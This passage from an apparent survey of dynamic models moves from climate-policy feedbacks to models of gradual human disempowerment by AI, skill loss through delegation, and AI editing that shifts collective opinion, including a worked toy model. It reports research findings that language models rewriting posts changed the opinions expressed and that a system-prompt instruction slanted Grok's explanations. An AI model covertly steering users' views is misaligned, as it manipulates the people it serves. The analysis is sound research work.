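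Two invented damage curves show why the choice of curve matters:

| Warming | Loss of output if loss = 0.25 × T² | Loss of output if loss = 0.0625 × T⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 2 °C | 1% | 1% |
| 4 °C | 4% | 16% |

The two curves would be hard to tell apart using economic data from a world that has warmed by little more than 1 °C, but at 4 °C one curve gives a loss four times as large as the other.

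An opinion module adds more curves of this kind. Suppose that support for climate policy rises by somewhere between one and three percentage points for every 1% of output lost. At 4 °C, support could then rise by anywhere from 4 to 48 points, so a fourfold uncertainty in lost output becomes a twelvefold uncertainty in support.

This doesn't make the final temperature twelve times as uncertain, because if damage is severe, people cut emissions sooner, and the world may never reach 4 °C. A model without the opinion module still assumes a value for the increase in support, namely zero, which is outside the range in this example.

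Pindyck's objection applies most strongly when economists use a model to calculate a single figure, such as the best carbon tax. The objection is weaker when they use a model to test whether a feedback could reverse the effect of a policy, since they can try many curves and see whether the answer changes. Pindyck preferred to ask experts how likely very bad outcomes are. Modellers could ask political scientists similar questions about public reactions, but few people have any experience of how societies behave at 3 °C of warming.

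### "What if" scenarios and the cost of leaving people out

Fixed scenarios avoid many of these problems. A climate scientist who uses one claims only that if emissions follow this path, the world will warm by about this much. Readers can check the path, and the claim can be correct even if the path is unlikely, so people who disagree about politics can still accept the physics. For a similar reason, Fierro and colleagues left out climate damage so that they could see the effects of the carbon tax alone.

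Fixed scenarios are also useful for advising policymakers. A minister who asks what would happen under a higher carbon tax gains little from a model that predicts what the minister will do. But a modeller can fix only the decision under study and let the rest of society respond, for example by setting the tax and calculating whether voters would keep it.

Critics reply that a scenario without public reactions is not neutral. Beckage and colleagues made this argument in 2020, asking why climate models have no humans in them. Wei Peng and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2021 that climate policy models need to "get real about people". Several of Peng's co-authors build IAMs themselves, including Valentina Bosetti, who helped create WITCH.

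Mathias and colleagues give two examples of what such models leave out. In France, a fuel tax led to weekly protests by people who supported climate action but objected to how the tax affected them, particularly in rural areas. In the United States, companies and campaign groups lobbied over the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions. Mathias and colleagues cite an estimate that this lobbying cost society US$60 billion. A model in which the government introduces a tax and keeps it would leave out both the protests and the lobbying. Mathias and colleagues want modellers to draw on branches of economics that already study psychology, inequality and political power.

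Fixed scenarios still suit comparisons between climate models, but they are less suitable for judging whether a policy will last, because that depends on the reactions they leave out. A modeller can also run the same model with fixed and with responsive opinion to see how much of the result comes from the opinion module.

*Feasible climate policies in a democracy with a climate-denying party* (2024) improves on this simple comparison. The study uses an agent-based IAM with two parties, one of which is unwilling to protect the climate. In one version there are no elections and the green party always governs. In another, a coin toss every four years decides which party governs. In the third, the chance of re-election depends on the economy and on global warming.

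The coin toss is a useful control. Comparing it with permanent green government shows how much harm interruptions to climate policy do, whatever their cause, and comparing it with the responsive elections shows whether voters' reactions to events matter. The second comparison is fair only if the green party governs for about the same share of the time in both versions. Otherwise, responsive voters could lower emissions simply by electing the green party more often. If the party wins 70% of the responsive elections, for example, the coin should favour it by 70 to 30.

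## Dynamic models of AI-driven disempowerment, and how they differ from the climate case

Voters can punish a government for a carbon tax because the government needs their votes, and usually their taxes and work as well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could weaken this kind of dependence in the economy, culture and the state at the same time. They describe how losses in one system could spread to the others, but do not express these links as equations. In 2026, other researchers modelled small parts of the problem, such as how people lose skills they hand over to AI.

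### Why institutions serve people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also simply because firms, governments and cultural movements cannot function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider this second kind of influence more important, and easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

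Firms pay people because they need labour, and people spend their wages on things they want. Labour has received about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and firms would have less reason to make what people want to buy. In a simple simulation in the paper, AI takes over every task within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before AI reaches the last task, so rising wages would not show that the danger had passed.

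Culture here means beliefs, values, customs, art and media. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep a harmful ideology going without relying on human followers.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and can ignore its citizens. The comparison is useful, but a modeller would also need to know how strong the effect is. Norway was already a democracy when it began producing oil in the 1970s, and it has remained one, so the effect of new revenue probably depends on the institutions that exist when the revenue arrives.

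Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live comfortably but control a shrinking share of what happens. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Economic output could grow in both cases, so it would be a poor measure of either.

### Six links without equations

The links between the three systems can help keep each one in check, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same links can also do harm. For decades, for example, tobacco companies used their money to influence both governments and public attitudes. In an appendix, Kulveit and colleagues describe six links between the systems, and climate modellers have already written equations for something similar to each one.

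| Link | How it works | Nearest counterpart in a climate model |
|---|---|---|
| Economy to culture | Companies advertise, sponsor the arts and buy media platforms | Green industries promote awareness of climate change (Di Benedetto and colleagues) |
| Economy to state | Companies lobby and donate, and politicians want growth | Industries lobby for or against a carbon price (Moore and colleagues) |
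| State to economy | Governments set taxes, property rights and trade rules | A carbon price changes investment and emissions |
| State to culture | Governments set school curricula, fund the arts and restrict speech | A new law changes what people think others approve of (Moore and colleagues) |
| Culture to state | Public opinion affects votes, and leaders share the culture around them | Public support moves the carbon price (Moore and colleagues) |
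| Culture to economy | Values affect what people buy and where they are willing to work | Attitudes affect whether people buy solar panels |

The climate models have no counterpart to AI's direct effects on each system, so a modeller would have to write the equations for these effects from scratch.

Whether the losses reinforce one another depends on the sign and size of the links. Suppose that AI directly removes 10 points of human influence from each system, and that every point lost in one system costs g points in each of the other two. The total loss L in each system then satisfies L = 10 + 2gL, or:

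L = 10 / (1 − 2g)

If g is 0.3, the loss is 25 points. If g is 0.5 or more, the loss keeps growing until people have no influence left. If the systems keep each other in check and g is −0.3, the loss is about 6 points. Nobody has estimated g, and it may well differ between links.

A single policy can also increase human influence over one system while reducing it over another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a government that taxes AI profits and distributes the money. This restores people's income but makes them dependent on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. A model with one overall measure of human influence would not show this tradeoff.

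### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. He argues that they contain only reinforcing feedbacks, whereas disruptive technology has repeatedly led to organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American film and television writers demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, and Jedlička thinks they may be better able to organise.

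He expects two opposing groups to form, one that earns its living from AI and one that has lost work or independence because of it. He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger worker protection than the United States, and China's government controls companies more tightly, so AI may spread at different speeds and with different results.

Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, so the criticism is partly overstated. They list strikes, protests and even revolution among the existing checks on power, and propose regulation, taxes and social norms to limit AI's influence. But they expect these checks to weaken. A strike achieves little if AI can do the strikers' work, and a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could suppress protests more easily. Countries that hold back may also fall behind those that do not, which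 would limit the value of Europe's stronger protections. The historical cases are inconclusive, since Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct effect.

Much of the disagreement is about timing, as a simple equation can show. It comes from neither paper. L is now the share of human influence already lost, p is the yearly pressure to replace people, and r is the strength of resistance:

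yearly change in L = p − r × L × (1 − L)

As L grows, people have more to protest about but less power to act, because only 1 − L of their influence remains. Resistance is therefore strongest when they have lost half their influence. If r is 0.2, resistance can offset a pressure of at most 0.05 a year. With p at 0.03, the loss stops at about 18%. With p at 0.06, resistance only slows the loss, and people lose all their influence in about 51 years, compared with 17 without resistance.

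Jedlička's strongest point is that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Suppose people have lost 10% of their influence but expect to lose half, and protest as if they already had. Resistance is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09 a year, enough to overcome even the higher pressure. Similarly, in the model of Bury and colleagues, warming peaked at a lower level when people looked further ahead. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt social change that expectations of advanced AI could cause before such AI exists.

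### Losing skills by not using them

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, modelled what happens to human skills when people delegate tasks to AI. Human capability H and the share of tasks people delegate, D, both run from 0 to 1:

change in H = α × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − β × H × D

change in D = D × (1 − D) × [γ × (K − H) + δ × D]

In the first equation, people learn by doing the tasks they keep, and they forget how to do the tasks they delegate. People who already have some skill learn faster. In the second, delegation spreads if AI's capability K is higher than people's own, and also if many others delegate.

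This social pressure means that people may delegate to an AI that is worse than they are. In the baseline settings, γ and δ are equal, so delegation spreads whenever D is greater than H − K. If people are fully capable and K is 0.85, delegation dies out when it starts at 5% but spreads when it starts at 20%.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 individuals with random differences. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when it was 0.90, and at 0.05 when it was 0.95. They concluded that K has a critical threshold near 0.85, and calculated from test scores that GPT-4 had reached it in March 2023.

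The threshold of AI capability (K) above which people lose much of their skill seems to depend as much on the people as on the AI. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and already delegate about 10% of tasks. An AI with K above 0.8 therefore outperforms most of them from the start. When Park and colleagues started the aggregate equations with a human capability of 0.95 and 2% delegation, people kept nearly all their skill for every K below 1. Their main text accordingly puts the threshold for the aggregate equations at 1, although the supplement elsewhere gives about 0.85 for both the equations and the simulation.

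They estimated the forgetting rate β from four earlier studies:

| Skill | Observed effect | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exam performance | Scores 17% lower after four sessions with GPT-4 | 0.047 per session |
| Endoscopy | Detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) 21% lower after 12 weeks with AI | 0.020 per week |
| Finding one's way | About 30% decline over 36 months of GPS use, inferred from a correlation | 0.010 per month |
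| Flying | 38% of pilots failed tests of situational awareness after long use of autopilots | 0.002 per month |

The model was bound to fit because it had only one observation for each rate, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the observations may not measure forgetting. The students scored lower than a group without GPT-4, but possibly because they had learned less. The rates also have different units. Park and colleagues say they differ by a factor of about 25, but when expressed per month, the endoscopy rate is more than 40 times the pilots' rate.

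Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet use as a proxy for delegation. Their three-parameter model explained 94.6% of the variation, and they ranked it above two models with 16 and 30 parameters. But the equation needs a starting value for each country. If they took these from the 2003 scores, the model effectively has 15 more parameters and would rank last by their own method. The test also leaves out the second equation, which the threshold depends on. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis still to be tested in long-term studies.

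The claim that lost skills are almost impossible to recover also looks doubtful. According to the supplement, people would need about 2,000 time steps to regain half their capability after AI disappeared. Solving the first equation with the same parameters gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. For comparison, people who delegate everything lose 95% of their capability in about 100 steps at the baseline forgetting rate. Dependence lasts in this model because people keep delegating.

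The aggregate equations predicted 46 to 152% more loss of capability than the simulation of individuals. If the simulated individuals lose 20% on average, for example, the aggregate equations give a loss of 29 to 50%. The equations treat everyone as average, while in the simulation some people delegate little and keep their skills. The gap is much larger than in *When Simple is Enough*, where the simple and detailed climate models mostly differed by less than 15%.

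Park and colleagues explain why some technologies do little harm by comparing the share of tasks that each one replaces. They put this share at 1% for calculators, 5% for the Industrial Revolution, 60% for slavery in ancient Rome and 80% for AI in 2030. These rough figures illustrate the idea but cannot test it.

They also tested a rule that reserves some tasks for people. With K at 0.9, reserving 20% of tasks raised final capability from 0.16 to 0.31. They describe this as a 92% increase, but people still end up with less than a third of full capability. The model has no wages, elections or opinions about AI, and K stays fixed throughout a run. People in the model therefore cannot notice the loss and vote for such a rule, so the modeller has to impose it.

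### A loop that does not close

AI developers train language models partly on text that people write. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, ask what happens if people think less and AI-written text fills the gap. Their model has three state variables: human cognition H, data quality Q and AI capability M. With some constants merged, the equations are:

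change in H = a × (1 − u) − b × u × H + education

change in Q = c × H − d × u × M + curation

change in M = e × Q − f × u × M + innovation

Here, u is how much people rely on AI, and the last term in each line stands for outside help. Wu and colleagues report that more reliance can tip the system from growth into decline, in which data becomes less varied and AI becomes weaker.

The printed equations do not support this. For any u above zero, they have exactly one equilibrium, and it is stable. If a and b are equal and there is no extra education, human cognition settles at (1 − u)/u, which is 4 when u is 0.2, 1 when u is 0.5 and 0.25 when u is 0.8. The decline is large but smooth. Wu and colleagues locate their threshold where the data-quality curve changes most sharply, which is not the same as a tipping point.

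The loop from people to data to AI and back to people is also incomplete. AI capability does not appear in the first equation, and reliance on AI is set outside the model, so better AI cannot change how much people think. Letting reliance grow as AI improves would close the loop and might produce a real tipping point. Wu and colleagues chose the parameter values for illustration and describe the work as conceptual.

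In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model AI capability as able to improve or harm human cognition. Their model separates reasoning about new problems from accumulated knowledge. If reasoning contributes too little to knowledge, the healthy equilibrium can disappear. But they write that irreversible cognitive decline due to AI is still a hypothesis. One study they review followed 54 adults through three 20-minute writing sessions over four months, which is too short to show permanent harm.

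### AI between writer and reader

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, model a social network in which AI edits what people write. They start from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people never entirely let go of their original opinion. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour):

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of what others appear to think

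apparent opinion = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The first equation uses λ for stubbornness. In the second, AI pulls every post towards its own neutral point ν, and does so more strongly when m is low. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the average opinion eventually shifts by:

one-off bias × (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ) × (1 − m)]

The one-off bias is the average change when AI edits everyone's original opinion once. If the average original opinion is 0.4, AI's neutral point is 0.8, and m is 0.9, the one-off bias is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04.

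| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Eventual shift in average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.19 |

A small bias in AI's edits grows if people are easily influenced, because they respond to the edited posts and AI then edits their replies. If people are very stubborn, the bias shrinks instead.

Unlike Wu and colleagues, Tsirtsis and colleagues measured one of their main inputs. They asked nine language models to draft or improve posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the original meaning. The models still tended to change the opinion expressed. For example, one of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism.

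They then simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the Gemma model's measured biases. When 60% of users let AI edit their posts, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This multiplier depends heavily on stubbornness. They assumed values for stubbornness, the share of people using AI and the users' original opinions, and also assumed that users accept every edit.

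In a separate test, they examined a feature on X in which the AI model Grok explains users' posts. Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice posts. The researchers traced this difference to one instruction from X, which tells Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without that instruction, they found no statistically significant bias. This is direct evidence that a company can change the slant of AI-written explanations, although the test didn't measure whether readers changed their minds.

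In the main model, the AI's bias stays the same whatever the public thinks. Users cannot react by leaving the platform, developers do not retrain the AI on the edited posts, and governments cannot regulate it. None of these AI models contains an economy or a state, so none couples the three systems that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### No thermometer

In a social–climate model, people's opinions can change emissions but not how strongly carbon dioxide traps heat, which physicists can measure separately. A model of disempowerment has no such fixed part, because wages, laws and government revenue all depend on what people do and expect.

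Expectations can therefore help to bring about what people expect. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Expecting the world to warm does not itself trap more heat, but expecting AI to replace workers could make that outcome more likely. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people who expect AI to take over a profession may stop training for it, which gives employers more reason to use AI.

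The temperature record also gives people an outside check on their beliefs. The agents in Janssen's model eventually notice when the simulated climate contradicts their worldview. In the climate model of Moore and colleagues, people misread the weather, but the weather does not cause their bias. AI, by contrast, may write the news summaries and answers that people use to judge it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much perception could matter. Suppose that AI directly reduces human influence by 30 points, and people win back half a point for every point of loss they notice. If they notice everything, the final loss L is 20 points (L = 30 − 0.5L). If they notice only 40% of it, the final loss is 25 points (L = 30 − 0.2L). People would win back even less if they noticed less as AI became more influential. AI could also help people notice more, for example by explaining a complicated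 law, so a modeller shouldn't assume that AI changes perception in one particular direction.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers culture the most dangerous case because people may not feel that they have lost anything if AI gradually changes what they value. This is possible but hard to test. People might be content because AI changed their values or because it made their lives better, and a model that treats contentment as proof of either would be assuming its conclusion.

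Old data are also less helpful for AI than for climate. The physics of carbon dioxide is the same as in 1900, so researchers can test their models against past climates. Labour's share of US output has been so stable that there is almost no evidence about how a democracy would behave if that share fell to 20%. AI's capabilities also change within months, so a persuasion rate measured this year may soon be out of date. One advantage of this speed is that researchers could test a model of AI adoption within a few years, whereas projections of warming in 2100 take much longer to check.

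### What researchers could measure

For each link, a modeller needs to know the quantities at both ends and how strongly one affects the other. Researchers measure the quantities far more often than the effects.

| Link | Available or possible measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI to economy | Business surveys of AI use; labour's share of output | How many important decisions companies leave to AI |
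| AI to culture | Persuasion trials; tests of AI edits; share of popular content made by AI | Lasting changes in what people value |
| AI to state | Records of AI use in courts, policing and lawmaking | Whether officials can still overrule it in practice |
| Economy to culture | Advertising spending; media ownership | How much either changes attitudes over many years |
| Economy to state | Lobbying records; donations; share of tax that comes from wages | Whether governments listen less as that share falls |
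| State to economy | Taxes, laws and spending | How companies would respond to limits on AI |
| State to culture | Surveys before and after a new law | How much of the change the law itself caused |
| Culture to state | Opinion polls, votes and later laws | How large a majority it takes to change AI policy |
| Culture to economy | Purchases, boycotts and job applications | Whether people will pay more for human work |

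Business surveys of AI adoption, for example, can show that more companies use AI, but they count a company that uses it to check spelling the same as one that lets it decide whom to fire. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. These measures would suit a model better, although companies might not want to disclose them.

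Persuasion trials measure an effect better because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to AI or to a human. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

To use such a result in an opinion equation, a modeller needs to know how many people have these conversations and how quickly the effect fades. Suppose one conversation moves a person's support for a policy by 5 points, and 10% of people have such a conversation each month. Average support rises by half a point a month at first. If a fifth of the accumulated effect fades every month, the total shift settles at 2.5 points, but if four fifths fade, it settles at about 0.6. The modeller also needs to know how often different AI systems argue for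 opposite sides, because their effects could cancel out.

Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture, a weighted average of four measures: how much popular culture people make, how much of it people rather than algorithms select, how much people interact with one another rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is. Citizens' assemblies would help set the weights. This could make the weights more legitimate, but a difference between two countries' scores might then reflect their weights rather than their cultures. A modeller could avoid this by using the four measures separately.

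The link between a state's need for its citizens and its willingness to listen to them is central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and may be the hardest to measure. Tax records show where governments get their money, and political scientists can compare countries before and after they discover oil. But oil doesn't staff an army or write laws, so those comparisons could underestimate AI's effect. They could also overestimate it in countries with strong courts and regular elections.

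## A worked example: adding a cultural variable to an economic and political model

The smallest model that joins culture, the economy and government needs one state variable for each. The one below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. It lets readers trace each result to the assumption that produced it.

- c is the share of people who follow a dominant AI source, meaning that they get most of their news and advice from it.
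- e is the share of production that does not need human labour.
- q is the strength of rules that protect human roles, from 0 (no rules) to 1 (full strength). A law that requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis would be one such rule.

The variables change as follows, with time in years:

dc/dt = κc(1 − c)[−β + ge + δ(2c − 1)]

de/dt = a(1 − e) − bqe

dq/dt = (1 − c − q)/τ

The first equation is Bury and colleagues' imitation equation, with automated production in place of warming. As before, κ is the social learning rate and δ is the strength of social norms, but β is now the net cost of following the source and ge is the benefit. In the second equation, companies automate a fraction a of the remaining human production each year, while rules return a fraction bq of automated production to people. In the third, the rules move towards 1 − c, the share of people who do not follow the source,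 with a delay of about τ years.

### What each link assumes

The benefit ge links the economy to culture. As more production runs without people, AI companies can spend more on promoting the source, and customers and job-seekers have more reason to use it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies investing heavily in frontier AI already own most of the largest social media sites.

This link leaves out competition between sources. Jedlička mentions that Elon Musk has promoted the chatbot Grok as "anti-woke" and that some Chinese models reportedly refuse politically sensitive questions. People might therefore divide between sources with different slants. The equation also leaves out homophily, which could keep such groups apart.

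The link from culture to the state assumes that followers do not support protective rules and everyone else does. The trials of AI persuasion suggest that a source could change people's views, but they do not show which way it would push them. A source that recommended stricter rules would reverse the sign of this link. The equation also has no elections, parties or courts.

The link from the state to the economy assumes that rules work equally well however automated production is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect companies to try harder to get around such rules as the rules become more costly. In that case, b would fall as e rose.

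The links form a reinforcing loop in which more followers lead to weaker rules, then more automation, then more followers. The model omits the other three links between the systems that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so companies cannot lobby, the state cannot influence culture through schools or laws on speech, and consumers cannot choose to pay more for human work. It also treats stronger rules as purely protective, although Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with the power to regulate culture could use that power against its citizens.

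### One number, two outcomes

Let β = 0.5, g = 1.5, δ = 0.4 and a = 0.02. At the start, 10% of people follow the source (c = 0.1) and the rules are strong (q = 0.9). Automated production starts at its balance point, where companies automate as much work each year as the rules return to people:

e = a / (a + bq)

The two runs differ only in b, the effectiveness of the rules. At full strength, the rules return 3% of automated production to people each year in the first run and 1.5% in the second.

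| | b = 0.03 | b = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| e at the start | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Square bracket at the start | −0.5 + 0.638 − 0.32 = −0.18 | −0.5 + 0.896 − 0.32 = +0.076 |
| Final c | 0 | 1 |
| Final q | 1 | 0 |
| Final e | 0.40 | 1 |

In the first run, the source loses its followers and the rules reach full strength. In the second, everybody eventually follows the source, the rules disappear, and production no longer needs human labour. The outcome switches at b = 0.0184. Since e and q both start in balance, κ and τ affect only how quickly the model reaches its final state.

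With κ = 1 and τ = 10, the second run goes like this:

| Year | c | q | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

Half the population follows the source after about 13 years, when automated production has hardly changed. Employment statistics alone would show no sign of the cultural shift until it was nearly complete. The economy then takes decades to catch up, and would take decades to recover if the rules were restored. This slow recovery is similar to the lasting changes in the 2018 climate model.

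At both values of b, the outcome depends on how many followers the source has to begin with. If the rules and the economy have adjusted to that number, the threshold is about 25% of the population when b is 0.03 but only 3.7% when b is 0.015. If b is below 0.0133, even a tiny group of followers grows.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model of how AI assistance affects people's capacity to adapt. The model has a stable low state, a stable high state and an unstable threshold between them. Once AI use passes a critical level, the high state disappears. Models with strong reinforcing feedback often produce such thresholds, so the resemblance is not evidence that real societies have them.

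### Two societies that look alike

Early data may not show whether a policy would work. In society A, which has the settings of the second run, people copy one another quickly (κ = 1), but the source has only a slight advantage. In society B, people copy one another slowly (κ = 0.2), but following the source costs less (β = 0.198), so the source has a large advantage.

| | Society A | Society B |
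|---|---|---|
| Bracket at the start | +0.076 | +0.378 |
| κ × bracket | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Followers after 5 years | 15% | 14% |
| Followers after 10 years | 28% | 20% |
| Bracket at the start if e is 0.1 lower | −0.074 | +0.228 |

A survey of 1,000 people could not reliably distinguish the two societies after five years, because its margin of error at this level is about two percentage points. But if both governments cut automated production by 0.1 at the start, the bracket falls by 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The source then loses followers in society A and still gains them in society B, but more slowly.

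Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, found a similar problem with epidemics. They simulated outbreaks with known parameters, added random noise, and tried to estimate the parameters from the first weeks or months of data. They could barely separate the transmission rate from the recovery rate using early case counts, because faster transmission combined with faster recovery can produce almost the same curve. Longer records usually helped, and adding the numbers of people currently infectious and already recovered helped a great deal.

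In society A, norms increasingly favour the source as it spreads. After a little over seven years the bracket exceeds 0.15, and the same cut in automation would no longer reverse the spread. If policymakers wait until surveys can clearly distinguish the two societies, the cut might no longer work in either.

A second kind of measurement could give an answer sooner. Researchers could ask the same people every few months whether they had switched sources and whom they had copied, which would help them estimate κ separately. They could also run a trial that raised the cost of following the source by 0.1. The bracket would become negative in society A (−0.024) but stay positive in society B (+0.278).

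Comparing countries is another option. Park and colleagues could not determine their learning rate from seven average mathematics scores for the OECD, since values between 0.0001 and 0.1 fitted about equally well. Their 15-country data narrowed the range to 0.008–0.038, because internet use differed between countries. This works only if the countries share the same learning rate, as Park and colleagues assumed.

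### When people push back

So far, people in the model never object to their growing dependence on AI. Jedlička's main complaint about gradual scenarios is that they leave out this objection. He draws on the psychological theory of reactance, which holds that people resist when they feel something threatens their freedom. The effect of this resistance depends on where in the model it is added.

In one version, people resist through politics. Suppose that AI has taken over the work of a share e of followers, and that these followers still support protective rules. The rules then move towards 1 − c(1 − e) instead of 1 − c. Starting from the same point with b = 0.015, everybody still ends up following the source, but q and e both settle at two thirds, so the rules survive and people still do a third of the work.

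The source spreads in this version because the rules are too ineffective to stop it. Even at full strength, they would lower e only to 0.57, which would leave the bracket slightly positive (+0.037) with 10% of people following the source.

In another version, people resist the source itself because they distrust anything so dominant. This version subtracts rc from the bracket, where r is the strength of the reaction. If r is below about 0.76, the source spreads more slowly but all three variables still reach their extremes. If r is higher, the source loses followers from the start. No value of r stops the spread halfway, because growing automation and norms outweigh the reaction once the source has begun to spread.

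The threshold is still there after both changes, and in the political version it rises only from 3.7% to about 4.5% of the population. Human labour no longer disappears in the political version, however. Its disappearance depends on followers abandoning the rules even after they lose their work, so a modeller who published only the original run would be presenting an assumption about voters as a finding about AI.

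### Runs with one link cut

A modeller should report what happens without the coupling, as Bury and colleagues did. The model here has several links, and cutting each one answers a different question. All the runs below use b = 0.015.

| Run | Final c | Final q | Final e |
|---|---|---|---|
| All links active | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rules frozen at 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Followers respond only to the starting value of e | 1 | 0 | 1 |
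| Share of followers frozen at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

If the rules stay at 0.9, e stays at 0.60 instead of rising to 1, so the weakening of the rules causes all of the extra automation. But everybody follows the source in both cases.

The third run is more surprising because all three variables still reach their extremes, even though automation no longer attracts more followers and the loop is therefore broken. The source starts with an advantage, norms strengthen that advantage, and the rules and human work decline as a result. A researcher who saw only the full run might attribute this outcome to a feedback loop between culture, politics and the economy, when a one-way chain would have been enough to produce it.

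The loop does matter near the threshold. With b = 0.03, the source needs a following of about 25% of the population to keep spreading when the rules and the economy respond, and 33% when the rules stay at 0.9. The loop also makes the outcome harder to reverse. In the second run, once nearly everybody follows the source and the economy has fully adjusted, β would have to rise by more than 1.40 to make people leave it. With frozen rules, a rise of just over 0.80 would be enough.

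### Other curves for the same link

The straight line ge is a guess, and a modeller should try other functional forms. *Identifying the sources of structural sensitivity in partially specified biological models* (Adamson and Morozov, 2020) uses the term structural sensitivity for cases where a model's behaviour depends on the precise form of its functions. The usual sensitivity tests can miss it because they vary only the parameters.

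The three curves below all give a benefit of 0 when e is 0 and 1.5 when e is 1. The last column rescales each curve to give the same benefit at the start as the straight line.

| Benefit of following the source | Bracket at the start (b = 0.015) | Source spreads if b is below | Bracket if e is 0.1 lower (rescaled curves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5e (straight line) | +0.076 | 0.0184 | −0.074 |
| 4.5e/(e + 2) (levels off) | +0.214 | 0.0276 | −0.045 |
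| 1.5e^1.2 (gets steeper) | −0.012 | 0.0145 | −0.101 |

The third curve is never more than about 0.10 below the straight line, but it reverses the outcome when b is 0.015. All three curves produce a threshold, but its position varies by a factor of nearly two. A modeller could therefore report with some confidence that the model has a threshold, but not that a particular country is on the safe side of it.

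Ecologists have found the same combination. *Bifurcation analysis of the predator–prey model with the Allee effect* compares three similar curves for the disadvantage predators face when they are few. All three curves gave the same overall pattern of possible outcomes, but for a fixed set of parameters the results could differ considerably from curve to curve.

The last column of the table rescales the curves to match the same current rate of spread, since every curve would have to fit that rate if researchers had measured it. *Bridging Theories for Ecosystem Stability Through Structural Sensitivity Analysis of Ecological Models* uses a related method, comparing models built in different ways while keeping their equilibria identical. With any of the three rescaled curves, cutting e by 0.1 would reverse the spread if κ is 1. The conclusion about the policy depends less on the choice of curve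 than on κ, so researchers should measure κ first.

This check is necessary even when a model fits past data well. Park and colleagues fitted four curves with two parameters each to the seven OECD averages. Their model explained 92% of the variation and a logistic decline explained 88%, a small difference with so few points. But the logistic curve predicted that people would regain their skills if AI disappeared, while Park and colleagues' model predicted almost no recovery.

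### Parameters that the data cannot separate

Some parameter sets produce identical results, so researchers can't tell them apart by collecting more data. In the first equation, κ multiplies everything in the bracket, so halving κ and doubling β, g and δ leaves every run unchanged. The strength of rules, q, has a similar problem because it has no natural unit. If researchers can measure it only on an arbitrary scale, they can't tell strict rules that work badly from mild rules that work well.

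A model of growing cells in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) has the same problem. Changes in the division rate and the maximum population can offset a higher death rate, so cell counts alone show only the combined effect. This ambiguity doesn't affect forecasts, because all the sets of parameter values that fit the data predict the same future, but it does matter when someone interprets one parameter by itself, for example by claiming that people in one country copy one another twice as fast as people in another.

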